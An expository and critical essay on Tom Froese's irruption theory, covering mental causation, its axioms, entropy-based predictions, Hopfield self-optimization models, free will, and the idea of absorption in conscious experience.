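# Tom Froese's irruption theory of consciousness and motivated agency

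## What problem does irruption theory address, and what does it claim?

Irruption theory is a proposal in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind about how a person's reasons, wishes and feelings can affect the body. Tom Froese, who devised it, is a cognitive scientist with a background in artificial life and complex systems. He heads the Embodied Cognitive Science Unit at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in Japan.

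Froese set out the theory in *Irruption Theory* (2023), extended it to conscious experience in *Irruption and Absorption* (2024), and restated it for neuroscientists in *Quantifying What Is Efficacious Yet Not Observable* (2026). He holds that the mind affects the body in its own right, but that no instrument can detect this effect as mental. The effect appears in measurements of brain and behaviour only as extra unpredictability.

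### Mental causation

Irruption theory is an answer to the old problem of mental causation. Against Professional Philosophy's *Consciousness Is a Form of Life* (2024) describes this as the problem of explaining what makes conscious minds causally effective and relevant in a fundamentally physical world. *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, by Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, uses an example from the philosophical literature. Sid climbs a hill because he wants to, but also because a complex process in his brain sets his legs moving. If the brain process is enough to move his legs, it is hard to see what his wanting to climb contributes.

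The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into an argument. Suppose that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The movement of Sid's legs is a physical event, so something physical, presumably in his nervous system, is sufficient to cause it. Suppose also that Sid's wish is distinct from that neural process. Then the wish does not cause the movement, unless the movement has two separate sufficient causes. Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by identifying the wish with the neural process. Others accept it and call the wish an epiphenomenon, a by-product with no effects of its own. Froese instead denies that the physical causes are sufficient.

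Froese also thinks the problem extends well beyond human consciousness. Neuroscientists say that certain cells in a rat's brain represent places. Even if they do, no one has explained how a cell's activity being *about* a place, as opposed to the electrical activity itself, could change what the neurons do next. Froese calls the general version the "hard problem of efficacy" and poses it for any organism that acts to achieve goals.

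### The enactive background

Froese approaches the problem from the enactive approach, which holds that mind arises from a living body's activity in its world and does not need internal representations at its base. The best-known early statement of this view is *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) trace it to Humberto Maturana and Varela's work on autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell, for instance, continually produces the parts that make it a cell, including its membrane.

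An organism constantly replaces its matter while keeping its form, and it keeps that form only as long as it works to maintain it. Enactive theorists call this condition precariousness. Beer and Di Paolo distinguish three kinds of fragility in it (systemic, processual and thermodynamic), using a "glider", a small pattern that travels across the grid of the computer simulation known as the Game of Life. A real organism has to take in energy and material from outside or it would starve, but if it were completely open it would dissolve into its surroundings, so it must keep regulating the balance.

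Because an organism can die, things can go well or badly for it. Di Paolo and two colleagues therefore defined value as the degree to which a situation affects the survival of a precarious, self-sustaining process such as an organism. "Sense-making" is the enactive term for how an organism deals with the world in light of that value. A bacterium swimming towards glucose treats it as something worth pursuing. Other substances can attract the bacterium too, so being an attractant is not simply one of glucose's chemical properties.

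Froese illustrates the difference between a "doing" and a mere "happening" with an animal searching for water and a river running dry. Nobody would say that the river had failed at anything. An animal that cannot find water has failed by its own standard, because its body begins to break down and this matters from the animal's point of view. *The irruption theory* (Froese and Koroma, 2024), an interview, discusses a planetary version in which the Earth falls into the Sun through some fluke of gravity. That would not be a failure either, because the planet does nothing to regulate its distance from the Sun. Froese calls doings motivated activity, which covers anything directed at an end because of the agent's own goals, desires, feelings, values or other reasons.

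Enactivists have written a great deal about where value comes from but much less about what it does. Froese takes the existence of motives for granted and asks only what effects they have.

### The complaint against top-down patterns

The usual enactive answer appeals to global patterns. In 2001 Thompson and Varela likened consciousness to an order parameter, a quantity that summarises what many parts are doing together. An order parameter might measure how closely an audience's claps coincide, or how closely a population of neurons fires in step. In this view, neurons jointly produce a large-scale pattern that in turn constrains the individual neurons, an influence philosophers call downward causation.

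Froese objects that somebody would first have to show that the order parameter has causal effects, and is not just convenient shorthand for what the neurons do to one another. Even if it does, he argues, the pattern would organise Sid's climbing whether or not it was anyone's wish, so the question of what the wish contributes would remain at this higher level. Wishes have conditions of success and failure, which a bare constraint on neural firing lacks. Froese and colleagues argue that those conditions would make no difference to what Sid does.

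They make the same criticism of the "autogen" of the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, a model of a very simple chemical system. In one process, molecules speed up each other's formation, and in another, a shell assembles itself. Each process supplies the conditions the other needs and stops it from running to exhaustion. Deacon regards the resulting tendency as directed at an end. But the chemistry specifies everything the autogen does, so deleting that end from the description would not change how the model runs. Enactive researchers once welcomed computer models meant to show that adaptive behaviour needs no internal representations. These models make the difficulty worse, because some of them suggest that adaptive behaviour needs no values either.

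The strength of this complaint depends on what one already thinks a motive is. An identity theorist can reply that if Sid's wish *is* the pattern, then the wish does whatever the pattern does, just as water puts out a fire when H2O molecules do. Froese would have to answer that the identity omits the normative side of wishing, which the identity theorist will deny. So the complaint does not refute the identity theory. It is a much bigger problem for those who want motives to be both irreducible and effective, as many enactive authors say they do. Cea (2023), in *On motivating irruptions*, criticizes Froese's positive proposal but agrees with him here. Cea adds that downward causation is supposed to run from a whole to its parts, and that neural events are not parts of an experience in that sense.

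### Three axioms

Froese therefore starts again, from three axioms:

1. *Motivational efficacy.* Motivations, as such, change something in the material basis of an agent's behaviour.
2. *Incomplete materiality.* Nobody can measure how motivations, as such, bring that change about.
3. *Underdetermined materiality.* The material basis of an agent's behaviour does not fully determine it.

The material basis is everything physically measurable in the brain, body and surroundings that contributes to a behaviour. The phrase "as such" rules out replacing the motive with a neural stand-in and treating the problem as solved.

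Froese bases the axiom of motivational efficacy, that people act because things matter to them, on first-person experience. In his 2024 example, he feels tension in his back, wants to relieve it, believes a stretch will help, and stretches. He takes this experience at face value. The axioms give little reason for a sceptic who thinks the sense of agency is an illusion to change their mind, since Froese defends this one mostly by arguing that it is compelling and that attempts to explain it away have their own problems.

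The case for incomplete materiality rests on observing people from outside. The philosopher and psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs, on whom Froese draws heavily, points out that examining a conscious person's body, however closely, never reveals subjective experience. This is easier to accept as a description of neuroscience so far than as a claim about what anyone could ever measure. An identity theorist would say that neuroscientists measure motives all the time but describe them differently.

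The two seem to clash, because if motives change the body, instruments should be able to detect the change. Froese replies that experience gives us no reason to expect a visible mechanism. When someone lifts a finger, it simply rises, and introspection doesn't reveal the nerve cells involved. Froese, Loh and Putri (2024), in *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction*, describe the body as opaque to the person living in it and uncertain to the scientist studying it. Failing to find motives among the physical causes would count against their efficacy only if the physical causes were complete, and underdetermined materiality is the claim that they are not.

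Froese supports that denial partly with physics. He cites John Conway and Simon Kochen's "free will theorem" as a reason to think that quantum theory has done away with the clockwork universe, although he and his colleagues elsewhere say more cautiously that measurement outcomes are undetermined on at least some interpretations of quantum mechanics. In 2024 he also gave an argument that doesn't rely on physics. If a desire as such made a difference to the stretch, then some change in the body cannot be derived from the preceding material causes, even in principle. This is valid enough if "as such" means "and not by way of anything physical", but it gives no reason to accept the denial to someone who doubts that motivations make a difference in that strong sense.

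Quantum indeterminacy supports only part of what the theory requires. Quantum chance, if it is real, occurs in nonliving things as much as in animals, and in standard quantum mechanics the physical state still determines the probability of each outcome, even when it doesn't determine which one occurs. Froese's theory also requires the amount of indeterminacy to vary with motivation, which is an addition to the physics.

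A reviewer of the 2023 article thought the theory read like classical Cartesian dualism, in which a separate mind acts on the physical world. In his reply, Froese agreed that he does not identify motives with matter but rejected the label. He wrote that mind and matter are "not one and not two": both belong to nature, and neither is fully separable from the other. He leaves open how mind influences matter and suspects that no explanation is possible. He also does not try to explain why consciousness exists. Closer to Truth's *Froese's Irruption Theory*, a summary he checked in February 2026, quotes him as saying that the theory assumes it does.

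### Irruption and entropy

Froese moves from the axioms to the working hypothesis that the more motivated an activity is, the less its material basis determines it. An irruption is the part of a bodily process's unpredictability that results from the mind making a difference to that process. The word comes from the Latin for a sudden or violent breaking in.

To put a number on unpredictability Froese turns to entropy as information theorists use the word, for the average uncertainty about which state a system will be found in. Claude Shannon defined it in 1948. If a system has several possible states, and *p* stands for the probability of each in turn, then

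H = −Σ p log2 p

where Σ means "add up over all the states" and the answer comes out in bits. A system that is certain to be in one state has an entropy of 0 bits. With two equally likely states it has 1 bit, and with four it has 2.

Entropy measures all the uncertainty in a brain recording, including uncertainty from equipment noise, unrecorded physical causes and the random motion of molecules. Irruption is only the part that comes from the mind, and isolating it is the main difficulty in testing the theory. For now, Froese treats a rise in entropy as an approximation of irruption, and he reads existing findings that brain activity becomes less predictable during mental effort as possible signs of it. The journalist Conor Feehly reports in *Consciousness may be more than the brain's output* that, according to Froese, the bursts look random because material measurement cannot reveal the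 values at work in them.

### Does the hypothesis follow?

Froese's OIST profile page presents disorder as an unavoidable result of the mind's involvement, which "can only manifest" to physiology as an outside source of noise. The abstract of the 2026 article says more cautiously that mental efficacy *may* show up as increased unpredictability. The cautious wording is right, because the hypothesis does not follow from the axioms alone.

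An influence can fit the pattern of all three axioms and still lower entropy. Tossing a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose a hidden influence makes 90% of tosses come up heads. The influence makes a difference, nobody can measure how it does so, and the measurable facts don't determine the outcome of any single toss. Yet the entropy falls to −(0.9 log2 0.9 + 0.1 log2 0.1), or about 0.47 bits, because the coin has become more predictable. An influence can also leave entropy unchanged. If a coin went from 90% tails to 90% heads, its behaviour would change drastically, but its entropy would be about 0.47 bits before and after.

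The step would be safe in a deterministic world, where the material basis fixes every next state. Someone who knew that basis would have no uncertainty left, so an unforeseeable interference could only add some. But according to underdetermined materiality, the material basis does not fix every next state. With background chance, a hidden influence can increase the uncertainty, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

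The reviewer who raised dualism also asked why irruptions should look random if motives cause them, since they ought to be correlated with those motives. Froese answered that they look random only to someone predicting from past material measurements, and that they do coincide with moments of motivated involvement. This answer is coherent. Suppose an invisible agent decides every coin toss and wants heads half the time and tails half the time, in an order that can't be predicted from the physical record. An observer would see an ordinary fair coin, while someone who knew the agent's wishes could predict every toss. But if the coin was already fair before the agent took over, its entropy for the observer was 1 bit then and is still 1 bit. Froese's reply therefore explains how a motivated process could look random, but not why it should look *more* random than an unmotivated one.

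That step needs a further premise, which Froese states. Irruptions are "arbitrary with respect to those material constraints" that hold a current behaviour in place. They loosen what the body is doing without pushing it towards anything in particular. The step then works, at least for the coin. Suppose a second, hidden fair coin decides each time whether to turn the first one over after it lands. A coin that fell heads 90% of the time now ends up heads half the time, and its entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1. A coin that was already fair stays at 1 bit. Independent interference of this kind never lowers the entropy.

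In 2023 Froese mostly asserted that the mind's influence is of this kind, with some support from the observation that nobody experiences steering their own neurons. That observation shows that we lack conscious access to the details, which is compatible with the mind having a quite definite influence. Another reviewer objected to the word "arbitrary" because what the material basis leaves open is specific to the kind of organism, which suggested selectivity and perhaps creativity. Froese conceded that not just anything can happen, and stressed that irruptions occur within a particular history of interaction between agent and environment.

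The 2026 summary on Closer to Truth gives a newer argument that intentions cannot act as an additional force because they have no mass, length or charge. On this view, they can only act as a pure number that scales existing fluctuations up or down. But a probability is also a pure number, so the same reasoning would allow intentions to change probabilities, such as shifting a coin's chance of heads from 50% to 90%. The argument also cannot by itself establish that action must amplify fluctuations, because a scaling factor can be smaller than one, and Froese himself holds that the mind damps fluctuations in perception.

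The best support comes from the physicist Karl Svozil, on whom Froese and colleagues rely. Svozil argued that anything outside the physical order could act on it only through an interface that would "employ gaps in the intrinsic laws of the universe", and that nobody inside the universe could predict the signals coming through. On a strict reading, this excludes the 90% coin, because observers could use its lasting bias towards heads to predict it better than chance, and could record that bias as another regularity of physics. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami then conjecture (their word) that a process becomes harder to compress into a short description when meaning influences it.

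This requirement is stronger than incomplete materiality, under which nobody can measure *how* motives act but their effects could still form a visible pattern. It also makes motives such as thirst harder to explain. Thirst follows fairly reliably from the state of the blood, and drinking follows fairly reliably from thirst. If thirst as such moved an animal towards water, its influence would follow a pattern, and a physiologist could predict much of it from a blood sample. To keep the influence patternless, Froese has to say that thirst only unsettles whatever the animal was doing before, and that the animal's body, shaped by its history, finds the way to the water.

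## How could added unpredictability produce fitting action and free will?

If thirst only unsettles an animal, its body has to turn the disturbance into a walk to the water. Froese treats this as part of an old problem about free will. Libertarians about free will believe that humans act freely and could not do so in a deterministic world. They face what Froese calls a double challenge. If matter determines everything a person does, the person's motives contribute nothing of their own. If matter leaves an action open and nothing else settles it, the action is random, and motives still contribute nothing.

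The worry about randomness is known as the luck objection. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to keep a promise, and everything about her up to the moment of choice, including her character and reasons, is compatible with either keeping or breaking it. If she keeps it, nothing about her explains why she did that instead of breaking it, so her choice looks like luck. Froese says that irruption theory solves the double challenge, and he bases this claim on three theses about the living body.

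### The three theses

The *irruption thesis* applies the axioms and the working hypothesis to the living body, which Froese describes as an incomplete system. He wonders whether this incompleteness comes from the circularity of metabolism, in which a cell's parts sustain the processes that produce those parts. If so, he suggests, irruptions may be changes in a whole system rather than in any one place. He leaves this idea to future work, and without that work the thesis gives no separate reason to accept the axioms or the hypothesis.

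According to the *scalability thesis*, the body is also a poised system, which enlarges microscopic irruptions until they affect behaviour. Froese needs this thesis because he thinks irruptions must be extremely small, or somebody would presumably have noticed them. Their smallness is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that they are changes in a whole system. He borrows an image from the philosopher Hans Jonas, of a cone standing on its tip, which the slightest push will topple. Real tissue is unlikely to be that finely balanced, so Froese turns to more robust kinds of sensitivity. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they change the system's whole course. The nervous system also shows 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones and no single scale dominates. One proposed origin of such noise is self-organized criticality, usually illustrated by a sandpile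 that steepens as grains fall on it, until one more grain can set off a slide of almost any size.

These mechanisms make it plausible that something tiny could have large effects, but they would enlarge any tiny disturbance, whatever its source. Suppose disturbances in some neural circuit keep doubling. One that starts at a ten-billionth of the size needed to change behaviour reaches that size after 34 doublings. But the random motion of molecules also disturbs the circuit, and a disturbance that starts a thousand times larger reaches that size ten doublings sooner. So Froese needs irruptions that can compete with ordinary molecular noise, or a reason why the body would preferentially amplify them. He says the detailed neurophysiology remains to be worked out. Chaos also can't provide the openness that the irruption thesis requires, because a chaotic system can be completely deterministic.

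The reply to the luck objection rests mainly on the *attunement thesis*. Since irruptions do not direct behaviour, Froese explains its fit with the situation by the agent's history, which has shaped the body to respond fittingly.

Froese's simplest model comes from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who built a machine called the homeostat in the 1940s. It had four linked units. Whenever a current in one of them strayed too far from its normal range, a switch moved that unit to a new, arbitrary setting. Ashby called these abrupt changes "breaks". They continued until the currents stayed within bounds, so no part of the homeostat had to work out which setting would restore stability.

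Animals rarely have time to search like this from scratch, and Froese thinks habit and bodily memory usually make the search unnecessary. A practised body can respond appropriately without a central controller that represents the future. In *4E Cognition and the Intention-Action Gap*, James and Froese (2025) compare habits to a car's lane-assist system, which guides the steering but seldom takes over. They describe a habit as a pattern that sustains itself, because each repetition strengthens the bodily and environmental conditions that make it likely to recur.

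### The self-optimization model

Froese's most detailed support for attunement comes from the self-optimization model, which the computer scientist Richard Watson and colleagues developed. It starts from a Hopfield network, named after the physicist John Hopfield. Each node in the network is in one of two states, +1 or −1, and a weight connects every pair of nodes. The energy of the whole network is

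E = −Σ w_ij s_i s_j

where s_i and s_j are the states of two nodes, w_ij is the weight between them, and the sum counts each pair once. A positive weight lowers the energy when the two nodes match, and a negative weight lowers it when they differ. The weights therefore act as constraints, and a low energy means that the network satisfies them well.

Each update multiplies the states of all the other nodes by their connecting weights, adds the results, and sets the node to +1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative. If each connection has the same weight in both directions, no update can raise the energy, so the network settles into a state that no single update can change. It may well get stuck in a poor state, because reaching a better one would require raising the energy first.

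Watson, Buckley and Mills (2009), in *The Effect of Hebbian Learning on Optimisation in Hopfield Networks*, found that a network can largely overcome this if it learns from the states in which it comes to rest. Woodward, Froese and Ikegami (2014), in *Neural coordination can be enhanced by occasional interruption of normal firing patterns*, set out the procedure in three steps:

1. Reset the nodes to a random configuration.
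2. Update them until the network settles.
3. Apply a little Hebbian learning, which adds a small multiple of s_i s_j to each weight. Nodes that ended up alike become more strongly tied to being alike, and nodes that ended up different become more strongly tied to being different.

The cycle then starts again with the new weights. The original weights still define the problem, so researchers use those to score each result.

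A four-node network can show what the resets and the learning do. Let w12 and w34 be 1 and the other four weights 0.4. All the weights are positive, so the network does best when all four nodes match. Suppose it has settled into the split state (1, 1, −1, −1). The two strong connections contribute 2 to the sum and the four weak ones −1.6, which gives E = −0.4. Node 3 receives 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, so it stays at −1. The other nodes keep their values for the same reason, so the network is stuck in the split state.

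If node 3 is now reset to 1 and node 4 updates next, node 4 receives 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.8 and also switches to 1. The network is then in the aligned state (1, 1, 1, 1), where E = −3.6. If node 3 updates before node 4 instead, it receives −0.2 and switches back. The reset makes the better state reachable, although it was not chosen to lead there.

Learning makes the change last. If each visit to the aligned state adds 0.1 to every weight, the input to node 3 in the split state rises from −0.2 to −0.1, then to 0, then to 0.1. If a node stays as it is when its input is exactly zero, the split state stops being stable after the third visit, and the network then leaves it without a reset.

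Visits to the split state do the reverse, strengthening the two strong connections and weakening the other four. This lowers the input to node 3 by 0.3 each time, so one visit to the split state undoes three visits to the aligned one. Random restarts also lead this small network to the two states equally often, so repeating the cycle would usually leave both stable. Something else must explain why good states tend to prevail in larger networks.

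The modelling papers give two reasons. First, in larger networks, deeper states tend to have wider basins of attraction, meaning that more starting points lead to them, so the network visits and reinforces them more often. Second, learning generalises. Woodward and colleagues explain that two resting states can share parts, so reinforcing one also reinforces others that partly resemble it. A very good combination can therefore become easier to reach before the network has ever visited it. Watson and colleagues stress this, because a process that only remembered good states it had already visited would be little use for finding new ones.

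Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese (2025), in *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks*, demonstrate the effect in a network of 100 nodes, with strong connections within groups of five and weak ones between the 20 groups. Starting from 50 random configurations, the network settled at many different energies without learning, but with learning it reached the same low-energy state wherever it started.

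To succeed, the network has to spend most of its time at rest, and it has to learn slowly, or it will entrench whatever mediocre states it visits early on. Even then, Weber and colleagues note, the surviving state may not be the best one under the original weights. In *On the use of associative memory in Hopfield networks*, Weber, Erdem and Froese (2023) found that learning can permanently erase critical information about a problem, after which the network settles on solutions that look optimal but are wrong for the task.

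Froese proposes that irruptions act as the resets. They would get the body out of its present behaviour and, over a lifetime, help it to become attuned. A reset of every node corresponds to the largest possible irruption, which is an odd picture of ordinary action, since someone who gets up to stretch doesn't first lose their balance and forget where they are. Froese also mentions a version of the model in which self-organized criticality produces resets of many sizes, which seems closer to what he needs.

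### Free will and the noisy trigger

In his 2024 account of free will, Froese agrees with libertarians that indeterminacy opens up a space of possible actions, and with determinists that people do not directly control which action occurs. He holds that people are free to widen this space or leave it as it is, and that the body's tendencies and the surroundings then settle the outcome. For example, when he stretches to relieve his back, his wish loosens his current posture. The stretch itself follows because his body has a long history of stretching and enough room to raise its arms.

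Many libertarians will find this disappointing. Ana wants to be the one who decides to keep her promise, but on Froese's view she can only make what she will do less settled. It is also unclear how she comes to widen her options. If she does it for a reason, that reason has selected one course over another, which is the kind of direct control Froese denies. If she does it for no reason, the widening seems merely to happen to her.

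Froese accepts that people lack the control they may think they have. He told a reviewer that the sense of agency cannot depend on control and may depend instead on a match between a movement and its motive. That could explain why people feel they are agents, but they could feel such a match in a deterministic world too.

His view looks more attractive in the debate about how voluntary movements begin. When experimenters ask people to move a finger whenever they like, electrical activity in the brain builds up gradually before the movement. Many researchers took this "readiness potential" to show that the brain decides before the person does. The neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and colleagues instead proposed a model in which neural activity drifts up and down at random, and the finger moves when the activity crosses a threshold. To see the readiness potential, researchers line up many recordings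 at the moment of movement and average them. Every recording ends with activity crossing the threshold, so the average slopes upwards even if the brain decided nothing at the start of the slope.

This removes one argument against free will but raises the question of whether the noise that starts the movement belongs to the agent. Froese quotes a source saying that those who attribute the action to the agent must make a case for "the noisy trigger being part of or attributable to the agent". He answers that some of the noise consists of irruptions, which by definition belong to the agent.

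But a definition can't establish that an irruption triggered any particular movement, and in Schurger's model ordinary noise can trigger the movement equally well. The finger task is also an unusually favorable case for Froese, because the participants have already agreed to move and have no reason to prefer one moment to another. The trigger only has to settle the timing, whereas in Ana's case it matters which action she performs.

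### Does luck remain?

Cea argues that the self-optimization model does not remove luck. The network improves because it alternates between settling and disruption, and because its weights preserve traces of where it has settled. Since this explanation needs no motive, Cea concludes that such systems adapt "entirely in virtue of nonmotivational properties". Froese had made the same complaint about enactivists who appeal to order parameters.

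Froese's partial answer is that motives supply the resets in a living animal, whereas a program supplies them in a simulation. That would give motives an effect of their own. But another of his replies undercuts this answer. A reviewer asked how computer models could support the theory when computers are not underdetermined. Froese replied that he uses the models as thought experiments about the downstream effects of random changes, and that the source of the randomness doesn't matter for this purpose. This is a fair defence of the simulations, but if the source doesn't matter, resets from molecular noise would serve an animal just as well as resets from its motives.

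The bigger difficulty is that a reset doesn't specify what to do. Suppose Sid wants to climb the hill on Monday and to stay at the bottom on Tuesday. On both days his wish loosens whatever he is doing, without pushing him towards climbing or staying. If he climbs on Monday and stays put on Tuesday, his body and surroundings have to account for the difference. Someone who identifies Sid's wishes with states of his brain can say that the wishes guided him, but Froese can't, because he rejects that identity. If one grants his axioms, Sid's wish has an effect, but the effect doesn't depend on what the wish is for.

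New intentions raise the same problem. Two friends can agree that one will touch her left ear when a bell rings, and she will probably do it, though she has never practised it. Froese could plausibly say that the conversation briefly attuned her body to the bell, but then the physical trace of the conversation selects the action.

Undirected changes can produce directed behaviour if their timing depends on how things are going. *E. coli* bacteria swim in a fairly straight line, then tumble and set off in a random new direction. They tumble less often while the concentration of food is rising, so they drift towards the food even though no tumble is aimed at it. Froese could say that motives likewise disrupt an activity when it is going badly and leave it alone when it is going well.

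This would fit Cea's suggestion that future work start from the background feeling of being alive. Cea thinks this feeling inclines an organism to act or not, and to preserve or change its present state. An anxious animal would then undergo more irruptions than a relaxed one and keep changing its behaviour until the anxiety passed.

This is probably Froese's best reply to the luck objection, but it has two problems. In *E. coli*, a chemical pathway controls the tumbling, with no evident need for a motive as such. If an animal's irruptions similarly followed its body chemistry, they would be about as predictable as thirst, and they too would have a physical explanation. Trial and error also seems too slow for much of what people do, since someone who wants to post a letter doesn't try several other errands first.

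James and Froese ask why people so often fail to do what they intend. They cite research in which people failed to act on their intentions about half the time. Instead of relying on willpower, they recommend working on the habits, surroundings and relationships that support an action. They also recommend occasional shocks that break up old patterns, such as unfamiliar music, hard exercise or a retreat. Sighs, yawns and spontaneous stretches may be shocks that the body produces by itself. James and Froese also mention Froese's speculation that consciousness produces some shocks too, in the form of irruptions.

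This gives some substance to the idea of freedom without direct control, because people can spend months shaping the circumstances that will later influence what they do. But they also do that shaping on purpose. Someone who leaves running shoes by the door chooses shoes rather than an umbrella because they intend to run. The failure of half of all intentions doesn't settle much either, since forgetfulness and stubborn habits would also explain it. Any account still has to explain why the other half lead to what the person intended.

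James and Froese also observe that we are drawn to drink water when we are thirsty and don't notice it when we are not. Thirst does more than make behaviour less predictable, because it makes the water stand out. Unless this effect comes entirely from the body's physical need for water, thirst as such gives behaviour a direction, and irruptions are not arbitrary.

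## How does the theory account for conscious experience?

Froese's 2023 article looked only at how the mind affects the body, and in Froese and Koroma's interview he calls it "a little bit simplistic" for that reason. The 2024 article adds how the body affects the mind. For example, a lack of water in the body has to make someone feel thirsty before thirst can unsettle them. This addition brings in the "hard problem" of consciousness, which the article treats as the question of how anything that happens in a body can make a difference to what someone experiences.

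### The black box

Froese treats the mind as a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs can be observed but whose inner workings cannot. In his theory, the mind and body affect each other. Irruption is the trace the mind leaves when it affects the body. Absorption is the trace left when a bodily process affects the mind, and it takes the form of an unpredictable loss of variability in that process.

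Froese's example of stretching a tense back includes both absorption and irruption. Feeling the tension is absorption, raising his arms because he wants relief involves irruption, and feeling better in the new posture is absorption again.

Because a person's feelings and wishes don't show up in measurements of the body, Froese gives up the search for a "bridge locus", a place in the brain where neural activity corresponds directly enough to experience to link the two. He treats the link between mind and body as a black box and looks for changes in the activity on either side of it.

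### Why experience should use up variability

In Thoughtforms Life's *Tom Froese and Michael Levin discuss Tom's Irruption theory*, Froese tells the biologist Michael Levin that when a brain process changes what someone experiences, it has an effect that no neuroscientist can measure. In his view, the difference the process would otherwise have made in the brain appears in experience instead, so the neuroscientist finds less variability in the brain than expected.

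Froese insists that the presence of experience must change something physical. Many philosophers think that experience depends on the brain without affecting it. On that view, a neural process could run in exactly the same way whether or not anyone felt anything. Froese objects that experience would then leave no trace.

Even if a neural process must change when it affects experience, it need not lose information. It might affect experience while keeping all its effects on other neurons, just as photocopying a page leaves the original intact. Froese needs information to leave the brain when it enters the mind. It is hard to see what justifies this assumption, since he also holds that nobody can know what happens inside the black box between mind and matter.

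The summary on Closer to Truth adds that the mind eventually returns what it absorbs, through irruptions, because otherwise it would be a sink for entropy and might violate conservation principles. But entropy isn't conserved. It can fall in an open system such as a brain as long as it rises by at least as much in the surroundings. The proposed balance also fits poorly with ordinary life. Someone who watches a long film and then falls asleep has taken in a lot and done very little, so the mind would have to store the difference.

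### What lost variability looks like

Froese predicts that absorption raises the shared variance of neurons, meaning how much they vary together, and that irruption lowers it. Suppose 100 neurons each have an even chance of firing or staying silent at a given moment. If they are independent, recording what the whole group does takes 100 bits. If they always fire together, their shared variance is high and the record can be compressed to 1 bit, because the state of any one neuron reveals the state of the other 99.

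However, lost variability and shared variance don't always occur together. If all 100 neurons fall silent, their entropy drops to 0 bits, but they have no variance left to share. If independent neurons become locked together, each one still fires half the time, so someone recording a single neuron would see no change. A test of absorption has to specify which of these changes counts.

The Closer to Truth summary highlights neural synchrony. Many groups of neurons fire rhythmically, and noise makes their rhythms drift apart. If the mind dampens that noise when it perceives something, the rhythms will stay synchronized. Enactive researchers had long associated large-scale synchrony with meaningful perception, and Froese's theory gives a reason to expect the two together.

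Froese finds support in several existing ideas. The mathematician Jürgen Jost has proposed that the felt qualities of experience result from an efficient compression of information about earlier experiences. Others describe consciousness through order parameters. Froese had refused to identify these with motives, but he can still treat them as traces of absorption. He also cites information closure theory, which links consciousness to processes whose future can be predicted about as well from their own past alone as from their past and surroundings together. Froese interprets this closure as reduced variability, but a process can be closed to its surroundings and still be noisy.

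Froese overstates the agreement among researchers when he writes of a "broad consensus" that consciousness involves a shift from many dimensions of brain activity to few. Feehly's article for Big Think describes two prominent approaches that at least partly conflict with this claim. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to complexity as well as integration, and the entropic brain hypothesis associates psychedelic states with high entropy and deep anaesthesia with unusually low entropy.

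Seizures are a harder case. Froese tells Levin that absorption would reach its maximum if almost the whole brain fired in unison. He thinks agency would then collapse, but experience might continue or even intensify, and he notes that some people report life-changing religious experiences during seizures. However, people usually lose awareness during seizures that involve the whole brain and remember nothing afterwards. Ecstatic experiences tend to come from seizures confined to one part of the brain. Froese could reply that people may have experiences during whole-brain seizures and not remember them, but then those seizures are not evidence for his view either.

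Levin also asks about computers. Froese says that he used to resist applying the theory to them but is changing his mind, because they are almost "the perfect absorption devices". Engineers design them so that variation among electrons makes no difference to the program. He speculates that computers might therefore be rich in experience but unable to act on it, since error correction removes any unexplained change or else the system crashes. His only comment on language models is that their success hints at how much human speech is habit. His suggestion about computers conflicts with his own definition of absorption as a loss of variability that is unexpected given the physical facts, because engineers know exactly why their circuits suppress noise.

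### Accepting the gap

Irruption theory doesn't explain why experience exists, and Froese doesn't claim that it does. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that minds are computations, draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen for the conditions under which a system can be conscious, and on Froese for how consciousness, once present, might have causal effects. Froese speculated in the Koroma interview that an inner point of view might come from the self-reference of self-producing systems such as cells, but the theory doesn't depend on this.

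Froese argues that the gap between physical processes and experience is permanent. He agrees with the philosopher Daniel Hutto that the hard problem asks for an intelligible link between the two, and that nobody could supply one even in principle. Critics of consciousness science often complain that no theory shows why binding information together should *necessarily* produce experience, and Froese thinks no theory ever could.

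Froese draws on the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who identified two principles behind science. The first is that nature is understandable. The second, objectification, is that scientists describe the world as if they were not part of it. Froese argues that the two together exclude the conscious subject from the scientific worldview, even though science depends on conscious observers. He therefore keeps objectification and relaxes the demand that nature always be understandable.

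Froese denies that this is mysterianism, the view that the mind–body problem is beyond human understanding. He argues that mysterians give up on inquiry, while he turns a question about intelligibility into one about predictability, which researchers can investigate. Even if they never understand how a wish moves an arm, they can measure how unpredictable the arm's movement or the brain's activity becomes.

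This sets Froese apart from mysterians in what he does next, but less so in what he believes. Mysterianism is a view about whether consciousness can be explained, so a mysterian can still measure brains. Colin McGinn, the philosopher most associated with the view, thinks that an explanation exists but human minds cannot grasp it. Froese seems to think that there is no explanation, which is more pessimistic.

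### Action, perception and choking

If action adds variability and perception removes it, the two should interfere with each other. Froese infers that the processes behind them should occur in different parts of the body or, where they share a part, at different times. He points out that the brain's motor regions are mostly distinct from its sensory regions, and that rhythms are found throughout living things. A wave of activity travelling across the brain might be an especially good solution, since it would let each region alternate between the two processes. He also cites a hypothesis that conscious moments occur in irregular cycles, whenever activity across the brain becomes integrated.

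These facts fit the theory, but neuroscientists already knew them and have other explanations. Sensory and motor regions connect to different organs, and keeping related neurons close together saves wiring. Circuits in which some neurons excite and others inhibit readily produce rhythms. The best everyday example of alternation is that people see poorly while their eyes jump from one point to another, but this may instead happen because the brain uses its own motor commands to discount the blur it is about to cause. Touch is harder for the theory to explain, because people learn what is in their pocket by moving their fingers, apparently feeling and acting at once. Froese could answer that the two alternate too quickly to notice, but he would then need to say how quickly.

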